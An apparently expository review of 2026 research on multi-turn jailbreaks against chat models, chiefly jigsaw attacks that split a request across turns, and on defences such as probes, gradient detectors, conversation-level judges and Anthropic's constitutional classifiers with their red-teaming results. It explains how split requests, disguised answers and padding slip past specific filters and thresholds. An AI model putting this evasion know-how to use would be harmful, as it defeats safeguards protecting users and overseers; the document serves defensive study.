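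Using only single exchanges, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to tell harmful replies from harmless ones. On examples held back from training, the probes were 99.7% accurate for the standard model and 99.9% for the hardened one. According to the paper, the researchers split the examples at random by token, so parts of the same reply could appear in both training and testing. The probes may be somewhat less accurate on entirely new replies.

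The researchers then applied the probes to five successful Crescendo conversations, keeping the final harmful reply the same and varying how many of the preceding turns were in the model's context. With more turns included, the probes generally classified less of the reply as harmful, and the sharpest drop usually came with the first turn added. The probes placed the reply closer to the harmless examples than to the harmful ones when the whole conversation was included, but rated it much more harmful when a direct request replaced the conversation.

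Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that no single message in the conversation is harmful enough to push the model out of its "benign" region and into the state that would trigger a refusal. When they prevented the final reply from drawing on the model's earlier replies, the final reply registered as more harmful in some conversations, but the effect was much smaller in others. Putting the whole history into one user message changed almost nothing. So although Crescendo relies on text the model has written, these models didn't seem to treat that text differently because it was their own.

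The study covers only five conversations, one family of small models and one attack. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may respond to some other difference between Crescendo conversations and the training examples. For example, a reply that follows several turns about history may be unlike anything in a training set of single exchanges.

### A signal that grows during the conversation

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, September 2026) suggests that a model's internal activity does reflect the harm, in a form that a single-message probe can miss. Husieva and Alvarez tested versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using Crescendo, X-Teaming and ActorAttack, which approaches the subject through related people and things. They ran the attacks on 100 harmful goals and matching conversations on 100 harmless goals about the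 same topics, then calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two. They then checked whether this difference, treated as a direction, could separate harmful from harmless conversations about other goals.

Separation was weak in the early turns and improved as the attack progressed, most clearly for Crescendo and ActorAttack. It was best when the model had the whole conversation, and it usually got worse when the researchers removed the history or compressed it into one message. The harmfulness direction had little in common with the direction that distinguished successful attacks from failed ones, which the researchers used as a stand-in for refusal. They conclude that the model represents the harm increasingly clearly but doesn't refuse, so these attacks don't work by hiding harm from it.

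This doesn't necessarily contradict Bullwinkel and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues applied a probe trained on single exchanges to the model's reply. Husieva and Alvarez measured activity around the end of the user's message and derived their strongest direction from whole conversations. A conversation could well contain a clear sign of harm that a single-exchange probe doesn't detect. Husieva and Alvarez's direction may also partly reflect the style of an attack, since the harmful goals came with attack conversations and the harmless goals with ordinary ones. Their findings are correlations, as they acknowledge, so they don't establish that the gap between harmfulness and refusal causes the attacks to succeed.

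Neither study tested requests split into fragments. In a jigsaw attack there is no reason to expect the gradual increase that Husieva and Alvarez found, because "How do I bake a" and "blue" are no more harmful together than apart. If the model detects the harm, the signal should appear suddenly, either when the last fragment arrives or when the model starts to join the pieces. Yang and colleagues' models sometimes refused as soon as they had the last fragment, so in those cases at least, they detected the harm before being told to answer. Repeating the probe experiment on split requests would show how often models detect the harm this early, and whether the signal is also present when they go on to answer.

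### Gradients and the user's messages

Another September 2026 paper, *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues), tested an adapted version of GradSafe, a detector that needs access to a model's internals. GradSafe pairs the user's text with the beginning of a compliant reply and calculates a gradient, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. Unsafe requests tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so a close match to that direction is a warning sign.

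The detector reads only the user's messages. The researchers had it score them one at a time, in groups of consecutive messages, or all together, and took the highest score. They compared 537 human-written attacks with 2,000 real conversations of similar length. The attacks are the same ones that Ha and colleagues converted into single prompts. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

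| Messages scored together | Human-written attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Successful Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Three | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Seven | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

More context made the detector worse on Llama. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which each harmless message pulls the gradient away from the unsafe direction. The detector barely worked on Qwen, but it did slightly better with the full context, so the dilution may be specific to Llama.

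Scores well below 0.5 in the Crescendo column mean that the user's side of a successful escalation looked more innocent than ordinary conversation. Llama Guard 3, limited to the same user messages, ranked the attacks even lower, at 0.14 to 0.19. These results are consistent with the harmful content being mostly in the model's replies, which neither detector could read.

The detector's results also depended heavily on which harmless conversations were used for comparison. Against 183 artificial ones, it reached 0.98 on the human-written attacks when it scored three messages at a time. But a threshold that wrongly flagged 8.7% of those artificial conversations flagged 90.9% of the real harmless ones. A false-positive rate measured on artificial conversations may therefore be a poor guide to how a safeguard will behave with real users.

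Sheta and colleagues didn't test a jigsaw attack either. Their finding that context hurts detection can't be assumed to apply to one, because a single fragment gives the detector nothing to find, while all the fragments together contain the question. The gradient would probably reflect that question only if the model joins the pieces while reading them. The detector might react more readily to the rules that come with the fragments. Scoring one message at a time, it reached 0.90 on human-written attacks that inject instructions and 0.89 on a small group that dictate the format of the answer. Yang and colleagues' opening message does both. An attacker could leave out most of those rules, but the attack works less well without them.

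## Tests of filters that read the whole conversation

Several filters that read the whole conversation appeared in 2026, and most did well in their developers' tests. Those tests mainly used gradual escalation, role-play and sub-questions. None of the tests described below included a jigsaw attack, so the filters' ability to catch one can only be inferred from their designs and their results against the most similar attacks tested.

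### A general model as judge

The simplest filter is a language model that receives the full transcript and classifies the conversation as harmful or not. It can be an ordinary chat model or a moderation model such as Llama Guard 3 or Qwen3Guard.

Mishra and colleagues tested judges of both kinds on CRA-Bench, their collection of synthetic eight-turn conversations. Half are harmful, and half are harmless conversations on matching topics. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random harmful conversation outscores a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). GPT-4o-mini scored 1.000 on a version with three types of attack. On a version with five types, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.996 and Qwen3Guard scored 0.992.

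In one type, called "fragmentation", the user asks a series of harmless-looking questions and finally asks the model to combine the answers. This is sub-question decomposition within one conversation, and it doesn't split any wording. These conversations were easy to recognise, since a crude measure of how far they had moved from their opening topic scored 0.999 on them. A judge could therefore do very well without working out what the questions added up to.

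The researchers then tested the filters on 750 human-written attacks and 222 ordinary conversations, all with three user messages. Qwen3Guard still scored 0.997, but Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695, so a near-perfect result on synthetic conversations doesn't guarantee a good one on human attacks. All the attacks escalated gradually, and the ordinary conversations matched them only in length, so a filter could do well just by detecting sensitive subjects.

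The paper also reports that both moderation models flagged every ordinary conversation at a threshold that caught 90% of the attacks. But Qwen3Guard's AUROC of 0.997 means that some threshold must catch at least 90% of attacks while flagging no more than about 6% of harmless conversations. Either the reported figure is wrong or the researchers chose the threshold badly.

### Running risk scores

Another design keeps a score for the conversation and updates it at every turn. Mishra and colleagues' own filter starts with three measurements:

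- how far the conversation has moved from its opening topic;
- how much sensitive information the model's replies have disclosed about people, organisations and places;
- whether the model is refusing or hedging less often than before.

Adding these measurements up with fixed weights gave an AUROC of only 0.598 on the first version of CRA-Bench. The researchers then trained a small network of about 52,000 parameters to read the measurements turn by turn, along with a few others such as reply length. The network scored 0.993, but part of that success came from recognising stock phrases. When GPT-4o-mini reworded the templates behind the conversations and the researchers retrained the network, it scored 0.829 overall and only 0.417 on the sub-question attacks. A variant designed to ignore the differences between attack types kept its overall score of 0.919 after the rewording.

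The researchers also left each type of attack out of training and then tested the network on it. On sub-question attacks, the AUROC was 0.161 after training on two other types and 0.339 after training on four, which means the network usually rated the harmless conversations as riskier than the attacks. A jigsaw attack would also be an unfamiliar type, and two of the three main measurements would provide little signal because the early replies are bare acknowledgements that disclose nothing and contain no refusals.

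On the human-written attacks, the network's AUROC was 0.919, but at the threshold chosen on synthetic conversations it caught only 20.7% of them. The network ranked the conversations well, but the threshold was wrong for these attacks. AUROC doesn't measure this problem because it doesn't depend on any particular threshold.

In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) show how to choose a threshold that carries a statistical guarantee. They collect attack conversations, label the point at which each becomes harmful, and choose the least strict threshold that stops enough of them in time. For example, to guarantee at least a 95% probability of stopping a new attack in time, the threshold must stop 95 of 99 collected attacks. The guarantee holds whatever score the filter uses, but it doesn't limit how many harmless conversations the filter interrupts, and a filter with a poor score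 will interrupt many.

The guarantee holds only if the new attack comes from the same mix as the collected ones. If the collection contained only escalation attacks, the guarantee would not cover jigsaw attacks, which split a request across turns. Even if jigsaw attacks made up 2% of the collection, a filter could miss all of them and still meet a target of catching 95% of attacks.

### Encoding each message, then the sequence

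*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage classifier built by researchers at the security company Zscaler. First, a language encoder turns each message into a list of numbers that summarises it. A second network then reads these summaries in order, with labels for who wrote each message, and can go back to individual words for detail. It estimates the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

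Encoding each message separately takes much less computation than a standard network, which compares every token with every other token. For a conversation of 24 messages with 256 tokens each, a standard network makes about 37.7 million comparisons per layer. Encoding the messages separately takes about 1.6 million, and the second network only compares the 24 summaries with one another and looks up some individual words.

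The researchers trained the classifier on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, of which 5,856 were attacks. In the table, recall is the share of attacks flagged, and precision is the share of flagged conversations that were attacks. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are high.

| Filter | Recall | Precision | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
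| Two-stage classifier | 92.1% | 95.9% | 0.9394 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 90.6% | 0.8691 | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 91.7% | 0.7682 | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full conversation, three separate checks | 47.1% | 85.3% | 0.6072 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four messages only | 36.2% | 88.5% | 0.5136 | 3.4% |

The F1 score reported for Claude Opus 4.7 appears to be a mistake. The model's recall and precision give an F1 of 0.840, which would make the new classifier's lead 0.10 instead of the reported 0.07.

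The comparison favours the classifier, which was trained on tens of thousands of labelled attacks, while Claude and Llama were general models used as judges. About 55% of the test attacks were synthetic and used strategies that also appeared in the training data. Hu and colleagues removed conversations that overlapped with the training set, but a new conversation that uses a familiar strategy is still easier to recognise than a new kind of attack.

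The attacks in this test closest to split wording were 111 coded conversations from Gibbs and colleagues' collection, in which the sensitive words appear intact in the key. Another 94 conversations spread a harmful aim over several innocent-looking steps, which is closer to sub-question decomposition. Together these are 3.5% of the attacks, and the paper gives no separate results for them. The classifier missed about 460 attacks, so it could have missed all 205 of these with the same recall.

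The design also makes joining fragments harder than it would be for a judge that reads the transcript as one text. The first stage never processes "blue" and "berry" together. The second stage could in principle learn to combine them. It clearly gets useful information from the sequence, because recall fell to 75.6% when the researchers replaced this stage with a simple average of the summaries. But none of the eight kinds of attack in the training data required joining parts of a word or sentence.

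### Checking the history and the latest reply

*THRD*, a defence that needs no training, combines three judgments by a language model. At each turn, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, have the model rate the newest message from 1 to 5 for risk. A second check labels the conversation's history safe or unsafe, and a third judges whether the model's latest reply might help someone cause harm. The score for turn *i* is

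*F*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ + (1 − (*R*ᵢ − 1)/4) × *H*ᵢ₋₁,

where *R*ᵢ is the rating of the newest message and *H*ᵢ₋₁ combines the other two judgments from the previous turn. The history counts fully when the newest message looks harmless (*R* = 1) and not at all when it is plainly dangerous (*R* = 5). A low score leads to a normal answer, a middling one to an answer with safety constraints, and a high one to a refusal.

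The researchers tested this defense against X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan and adapt an attack, and Tempest, which explores many branches of a conversation at once. Neither attack splits the wording of a request. On HarmBench requests, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 100% to 4.0% against Qwen2.5-7B and from 86.7% to 1.6% against Llama 3 8B. Without the history check, the rate against Llama was 26.1%, so reading earlier turns accounts for much of the protection.

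The reply check would do little against a jigsaw attack. It examines a reply only after the user has received it, and the result affects the score at the next turn. That can stop an escalating conversation partway, but in a jigsaw attack the first harmful reply usually gives the attacker the answer. The history check is more likely to work because it can read all the fragments once the last has arrived, one turn before the attacker asks the model to answer them.

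*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) has the chat model itself judge the conversation. Before each reply, the model lists any signs of manipulation in the conversation and makes the best case for an innocent reading of the user's intent and for a harmful one. It then rates the risk from 1 to 5 and decides whether to answer fully, answer cautiously or decline. The user sees only the reply, not this analysis.

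The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to do this and tested it against seven multi-turn attacks, two of which were not used in training. The attacks' average success rate fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. It was 55.1% with Llama Guard 3 adapted to conversations and 31.4% with the best rival defence. The two attacks left out of training succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time. The same training reduced the average for another model, Qwen3-8B, from 77.0% to 13.8%.

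None of the seven attacks splits up the wording of a request. The model's list of warning signs includes "task-splitting", defined as breaking a harmful aim into smaller requests. "Obfuscation", which covers codes and other ways of concealing a request, fits fragments better. The method may still suit jigsaw attacks, because the model more or less has to write out a split question to describe its harmful reading. GPT-4o refused more often when it could write the question out.

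During the attacks, the trained model detected at least one warning sign in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. This steady increase is typical of escalation, and some filters specifically check for it.

### A conversation that stays flat until the end

Suppose a filter scores the risk of each user message from 0 to 1. The invented scores below are for an escalating conversation about desserts and for the split blueberry question. The last column gives the scores of a filter that joins the fragments received so far and rates the result.

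| Turn | Escalation, each message alone | Split question, each message alone | Split question, fragments joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

A per-turn filter with a threshold of 0.7 misses both conversations. A rule that flags three score increases in a row catches the escalation at turn four but misses the split question, whose score rises only once, when the user asks the assistant to join the pieces.

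Adding up the scores from each turn doesn't reliably separate attacks from harmless conversations. With a limit of 1.0, the filter stops the escalation at turn four but misses the split question, which reaches only 0.7. Lowering the limit to 0.7 would catch the split question, but it would also stop every harmless conversation that scored 0.1 on each of seven turns.

The last column differs because the filter has recovered the question, but the rule for combining scores can still waste that information. The average over all five turns is only 0.42, and a rule that requires three increases is never triggered. The filter should act on a single high score, as Zhang and colleagues' method does, rather than wait for a trend.

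*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) proposes a scoring formula that avoids the weakness of averages. It is meant for programs that check traffic between an application and a model without running a language model themselves. These programs search each user message for suspicious phrases. The conversation's score is the score of its most suspicious message, plus 0.45 times the share of messages with a match, plus extra points for variety, steadily rising scores and near-repetition. The program blocks the conversation if the score reaches 0.7.

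A jigsaw attack might match one of these phrases, such as "remember this for later", which is worth 0.4. If only the first of five messages matched, the total would be 0.4 + 0.45/5 = 0.49, and the program would let the conversation through.

The formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks, with a false-positive rate of 1.2%. Nearly all of those attacks were artificial conversations assembled from suspicious sentences in existing jailbreak prompts. The formula caught none of the attacks in a collection of Crescendo-style conversations, because each message used innocent language. A rule designed to detect rising risk can therefore miss an escalation if it can't recognise the risk in each message.

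Ma and colleagues' defence also adds a penalty for a rising trend. But the condition as written holds whenever the score does not drop over three consecutive turns, so the penalty also applies when the score stays flat. That would help a little against a split question, but it would also penalise a harmless conversation that stays at the lowest score.

### False alarms, delay and long conversations

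Many people innocently send text in pieces, either by pressing Enter after every phrase or by pasting a long document in parts and asking the assistant to wait for the last one. None of the tests above includes a false-positive rate for these users. Hu and colleagues included harmless conversations chosen to resemble attacks, such as long ones, discussions of computer security and polite follow-up questions, but they don't describe any in which someone sends a single question in fragments.

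If developers added jigsaw attacks to the training data without harmless counterparts, the filter might learn to block requests because of their format. One of the filters in Gibbs and colleagues' trial seems to have had a similar problem, flagging nearly all harmless requests written in code. A filter should let the cherry pie question through even when it is split the same way as the blueberry one.

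Because real attacks are rare, even a filter with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. If one conversation in a thousand were an attack, Hu and colleagues' classifier would catch about 92 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 conversations and wrongly flag about 2,800 harmless conversations. Only about 3% of the flagged conversations would be attacks. The classifier's precision was 95.9% in a test where 42% of the conversations were attacks.

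False-positive rates can also change greatly with a small change in the threshold. One version of Mishra and colleagues' network flagged all 1,000 ordinary conversations at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. The researchers chose the higher threshold using those same conversations, so it might not work as well on a different service.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. After one refusal, Ma and colleagues' defence refuses every later request in the conversation. This reduced X-Teaming's success rate against Llama from 5.2% to 1.6%, but a user flagged by mistake would have to start a new conversation. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, has a category between passing and blocking. In its tests, 13.3% of one set of harmless prompts and 17.0% of another fell into this category, and the system blocked none of them.

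The delay these filters add varies widely. Mishra and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 took 84 milliseconds to check an eight-turn transcript, and they put Qwen3Guard at about 1.2 seconds on an ordinary processor. Ma and colleagues' checks took about 15 seconds per turn with one model and 22 with the other, mostly to analyse the conversation history, and few people would wait that long for every reply. Miah and colleagues' model wrote an average of 251 extra tokens before each reply in harmless conversations.

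Cost may be less of an obstacle. Mishra and colleagues consider GPT-4o-mini too slow and costly to judge conversations at scale, but they estimate that it costs $0.0003 per conversation, or $300 per million. If the judge reread the growing transcript at each of eight turns, it would process about four and a half times as much text, raising the cost to roughly $1,350 per million. Many businesses could afford that, although those with strict privacy rules may not want to send transcripts to another company.

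Hu and colleagues' classifier can miss attacks in long conversations because it keeps only the latest 24 messages, or twelve turns, and cuts each message to 256 tokens. The jigsaw attacks in Feng and colleagues' retests took ten or eleven turns, so they would just fit. A few harmless turns between the fragments would push the first fragment out of the classifier's input while the chat model could still read it, although the padding might also make it harder for the model to reassemble the question.

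Padding affects Corll's formula too. If every message matches a phrase worth 0.3, the total is 0.75 and the program blocks the conversation. Adding one harmless message for every four suspicious ones lowers the total to 0.66, and the program lets the conversation through.

### Judging the joined request

A simpler remedy, suggested by GPT-4o's refusals, is to have a separate model restate the user's request in full and then run an ordinary filter on the restatement. For the pie conversation, the filter would receive "How do I bake a blueberry pie?" and could block it like any direct request.

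This should also reduce false alarms, because the filter would judge the question itself, so the cherry pie question would pass whether the user sent it whole or in pieces. The service could save time by running the extra step only when a message refers to earlier text, which a jigsaw attack's final message has to do.

The restating model could still join the fragments incorrectly, refuse to write out a harmful question, or follow the attacker's instruction not to write it out. Developers could treat a refusal as a warning sign and tell the model to analyse the transcript, not follow instructions in it.

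The closest test involves models that read both images and text. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) examines a defence that transcribes any text in an image, adds it to what the user typed, and passes the combined text to a filter. If an attacker splits a request between the image and the message, the filter receives both parts.

The experiment didn't settle whether this works when each half is harmless alone but the combination is harmful, and the paper leaves that as an open problem. The researchers tried to divide requests by meaning, but the program that rewrote them kept putting the entire request in the image. When they cut requests by position instead, the target model often failed to put the pieces back together. One reply argued the opposite of what the request had asked for.

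A test on ordinary chat would need three sets of conversations: jigsaw attacks, the same harmful questions asked directly, and harmless questions split in the same ways. If restating the question works, the filter should block the first two sets about equally often and let the third through. Running a filter on the raw transcripts as well would show whether restating the question adds anything to reading the whole conversation.

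## Red-teaming of a deployed defence

Academic tests of conversation-level filters mostly use artificial or recorded attacks. Anthropic paid people to attack a filter system built for its own service, then redesigned the system, partly because attackers could get harmful requests past it by splitting them up. The earlier version checked the user's text and the model's reply separately, while the version Anthropic described in January 2026 checks the reply together with the conversation as the model writes it.

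### Two filters that worked separately

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Their "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. For example, the model may explain school chemistry but may not help someone obtain restricted chemicals. A language model generated training examples from the rules, which the researchers used to train two filters. The input filter read everything sent to the model. The output filter read only the reply and estimated, after each token, how likely the complete reply was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the reply off.

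The researchers intended each filter to compensate for the other's weaknesses. An output filter can't detect harmful content in a reply written in a private code, so they trained the input filter to block attempts to set up such a code. They also used automatically generated multi-turn attacks as training data.

The filters were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that get detailed answers to most questions in a subject. Here the subject was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where an attacker would need help with many separate steps. The developers invited 405 people to attack an early version, offering up to $15,000 for a method that worked on ten test questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. A more practical version refused over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts,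 compared with 14% for the model without filters. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

### Reconstruction attacks

Further testing found that the defence was vulnerable to reconstruction attacks and output obfuscation attacks (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters the pieces of a harmful request through harmless text and tells the model to find and join them. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings".

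The paper's example of a reconstruction attack puts all the pieces in one prompt. Several functions in a short program each return a few words, and the model must assemble them into a question and answer it in a disguised format. This is payload splitting in the original sense. The input filter had the whole request and still didn't recognise it, so giving a filter the full conversation may not be enough to stop a jigsaw attack.

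The same principle applies when a request is split across turns, because the model still has to join the pieces before it can answer. In a conversation, the pieces are separated by acknowledgements rather than by unrelated code. A filter that reads the whole conversation faces much the same problem in both cases.

A plain jigsaw attack would probably have got past only one of the earlier design's two filters. It asks for an answer in ordinary language, which the output filter could recognise and stop. To get past both filters, an attacker would also have to disguise the answer.

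### Judging the reply with the conversation

The new design replaces both filters with an exchange classifier. It first judges the prompt alone, as an input filter would. It then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes, each time with the full conversation as context. The system stores the results of computation on text it has already processed, so the classifier doesn't start again with every batch.

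Cunningham and colleagues found that reconstruction attacks often became detectable once the model began to reply. The model often reassembled the fragments in a form that resembled a cipher, and the classifier had learned to block ciphers.

With the toy assistant, an exchange classifier would receive "blue", "berry", the request to join them and the first lines of a recipe. Calling the filling "the fruit" would hide much less from it than from a filter that checks only the recipe. A jigsaw attack usually includes an instruction not to write out the joined question. This removes the most obvious clue, but the classifier can still compare the answer with the fragments and stop the reply before the user has all of it.

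The researchers gave the exchange classifier no special training. They used their input filter, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, and had it read the reply as well. The old output filter was a smaller model, so the new design also used a larger model to read replies, which raised the cost by about 50%. Either the larger model or the added context from the conversation could have improved the results. Running the larger model on replies alone would have shown how much the added context contributed.

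### What the red-teamers found

Participants in the later trials had to find one method that worked on eight dangerous questions. Language models graded each answer against a list of points based on an unprotected model's answers. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the unprotected model's score.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Production queries refused | Cost relative to separate filters |
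|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The exchange classifier had less than half as many vulnerabilities per query as the separate filters, but its rate is based on only two vulnerabilities. If both systems had been equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would have done at least this well about a quarter of the time. The evidence is better for the three newer systems together, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. A difference that large in their favour would occur by chance 4% to 5% of the time.

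Both calculations treat every query as an independent attempt, but one person may send thousands of queries while refining a single idea, so the true uncertainty is greater. The results support judging replies in context, but they can't show which of the three newer systems is the most robust.

Attacks on the new approach also took longer to find. Four methods got answers to all eight questions past the separate filters, after an average of 27 hours' work by the participants' estimates. Only one method did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Participants spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system. They found its one high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours, but no method got answers to all eight questions.

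The published counts don't separate reconstruction attacks from other kinds, or multi-turn attacks from single prompts, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from catching split requests.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce computation, the researchers checked all traffic with a small classifier and sent only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic, to a larger one. Because a flag from the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, the first stage can have many more false alarms. A split request that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so the researchers set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

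OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first stage looks for dangerous topics such as biology. A fragment like "berry" has no dangerous topic, so a topic filter might not flag it until someone joins the fragments or the reply makes the subject clear.

The first stage of the final system is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of internal activations the guarded model has already produced. In an example Cunningham and colleagues give using Google's Gemma models, a probe on the largest model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while running even a small separate model would take about 8 billion. The system sent about 5.5% of traffic on to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, then combined the two scores with almost equal weight.

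The probe's training suits requests that become harmful only at the end. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe must give a harm score after every token. Ordinary training would penalise it for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange. The researchers instead gave most weight to the points where the probe's score was highest, so it could give "How do I bake a" a low score and still give a high one later if the request became harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word would be less likely to cause a false alarm.

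The best probe missed around 1.4% of successful attacks in about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, nearly matching the Haiku 4.5 classifier. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. But the people who wrote those attacks weren't trying to fool the probe, and the experiment didn't separate requests split across turns from other attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that probes trained on single exchanges became less sensitive to Crescendo as the conversation grew, so the results on these recordings may not hold for long conversations.

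### How often it refuses ordinary users

The final system flagged 0.05% of production queries during a month-long shadow deployment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which it ran on real traffic without affecting what users received. Some flagged queries may have been harmful, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of queries.

Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the separate filters refused only 0.073%, and the final system's rate is about a third lower than that. The exchange classifier and the two-stage version refused slightly less than the final system. The final system's main advantage over them is that it needs less computation, which Anthropic puts at roughly 1% of the amount needed to run Claude Opus 4.

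A rate this low is easier to achieve when the filter covers only a few subjects that most users never mention. Scientists are likely to see more false alarms, since the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The study gives no false-positive rate for people who send text in fragments for harmless reasons.

### What the attacks cost the attacker

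Splitting a request and disguising the answer can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly. Under two attacks that both split the request and disguised the output, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second about half.

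This gives some protection against non-experts, who may be unable to tell which answers are wrong. It may also make the filters look more effective in the red-teaming results than they are, because an attack that got past them but produced a muddled answer would score too low to count as a vulnerability.

The two attacks don't show how much of the loss came from splitting and how much from the disguise. In a plain jigsaw attack, the attacker asks for an ordinary answer, so accuracy may fall less, although Laban and colleagues found that models do worse even on harmless tasks when users send them in pieces. Cunningham and colleagues regard the large difference between the two attacks as a warning, because it suggests that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

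### How far the results can be trusted

All four systems guarded against the same narrow set of weapons subjects, so the results provide little evidence about fraud, hate speech or most of the other subjects in Yang and colleagues' jigsaw trial.

The systems also protected different models. The separate filters guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the two-stage version guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 mattered much, because earlier work had found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. But the model's own behaviour can matter a great deal when requests are split. In Yang and colleagues' trial, models given the same kind of fragments refused at widely different rates.

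The rules of the trials also changed for the last two systems. The researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading lists, and paid more for universal jailbreaks, up to $35,000. The samples and higher payments should have helped the attackers, so they probably don't explain the lower vulnerability rates, but the new questions could have been either easier or harder.

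More seriously, a clean result from paid volunteers is weak evidence that a determined expert would fail. In 569,000 queries, no participant in the bounty programme found a method that got the two-stage version to answer all the questions, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system received about a third as many volunteer queries as the two-stage version.

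The vulnerability counts come from Anthropic's own programme. The company designed the system, ran the trials and chose how to grade them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* later appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and its acknowledgements list outside groups that also tested various versions, including British and American government institutes.

### Government testers

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute tested several versions of the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found universal jailbreaks that used methods including splitting harmful strings into harmless-looking parts within a wider text. Anthropic made targeted improvements in response. A different universal jailbreak, which encoded harmful exchanges,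 led the company to restructure its safeguards.

These testers had advantages that bounty participants and ordinary attackers lack. Anthropic gave them unprotected versions of the models, documentation of the safeguards and direct access to the classifiers' scores. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adjust it while monitoring those scores. Their success shows that fragmentation could defeat a production filter, but not how easily an ordinary user could do so.

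In June 2026, the American institute tested the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way to bypass the model's filters and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocked this technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The document says the institute's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extremely strong, but it gives no separate results for split requests.

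Fable 5's safeguards also cover cybersecurity, which is much closer to many users' everyday work than weapons are. At launch, the safeguards passed requests to a less capable model in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That figure is an upper limit and counts sessions, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries in the earlier trial. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related handovers by about 85%.

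### Split tasks in tests of a 2026 model

The most detailed recent results on split requests are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. In the card's standard multi-turn tests, a simulated user gradually steers the model towards a harmful outcome. The model did about as well as its predecessor. However, the tests cover gradual escalation, and Anthropic ran them without its production filters, so they provide little evidence of how either the model or the filters would handle a jigsaw attack.

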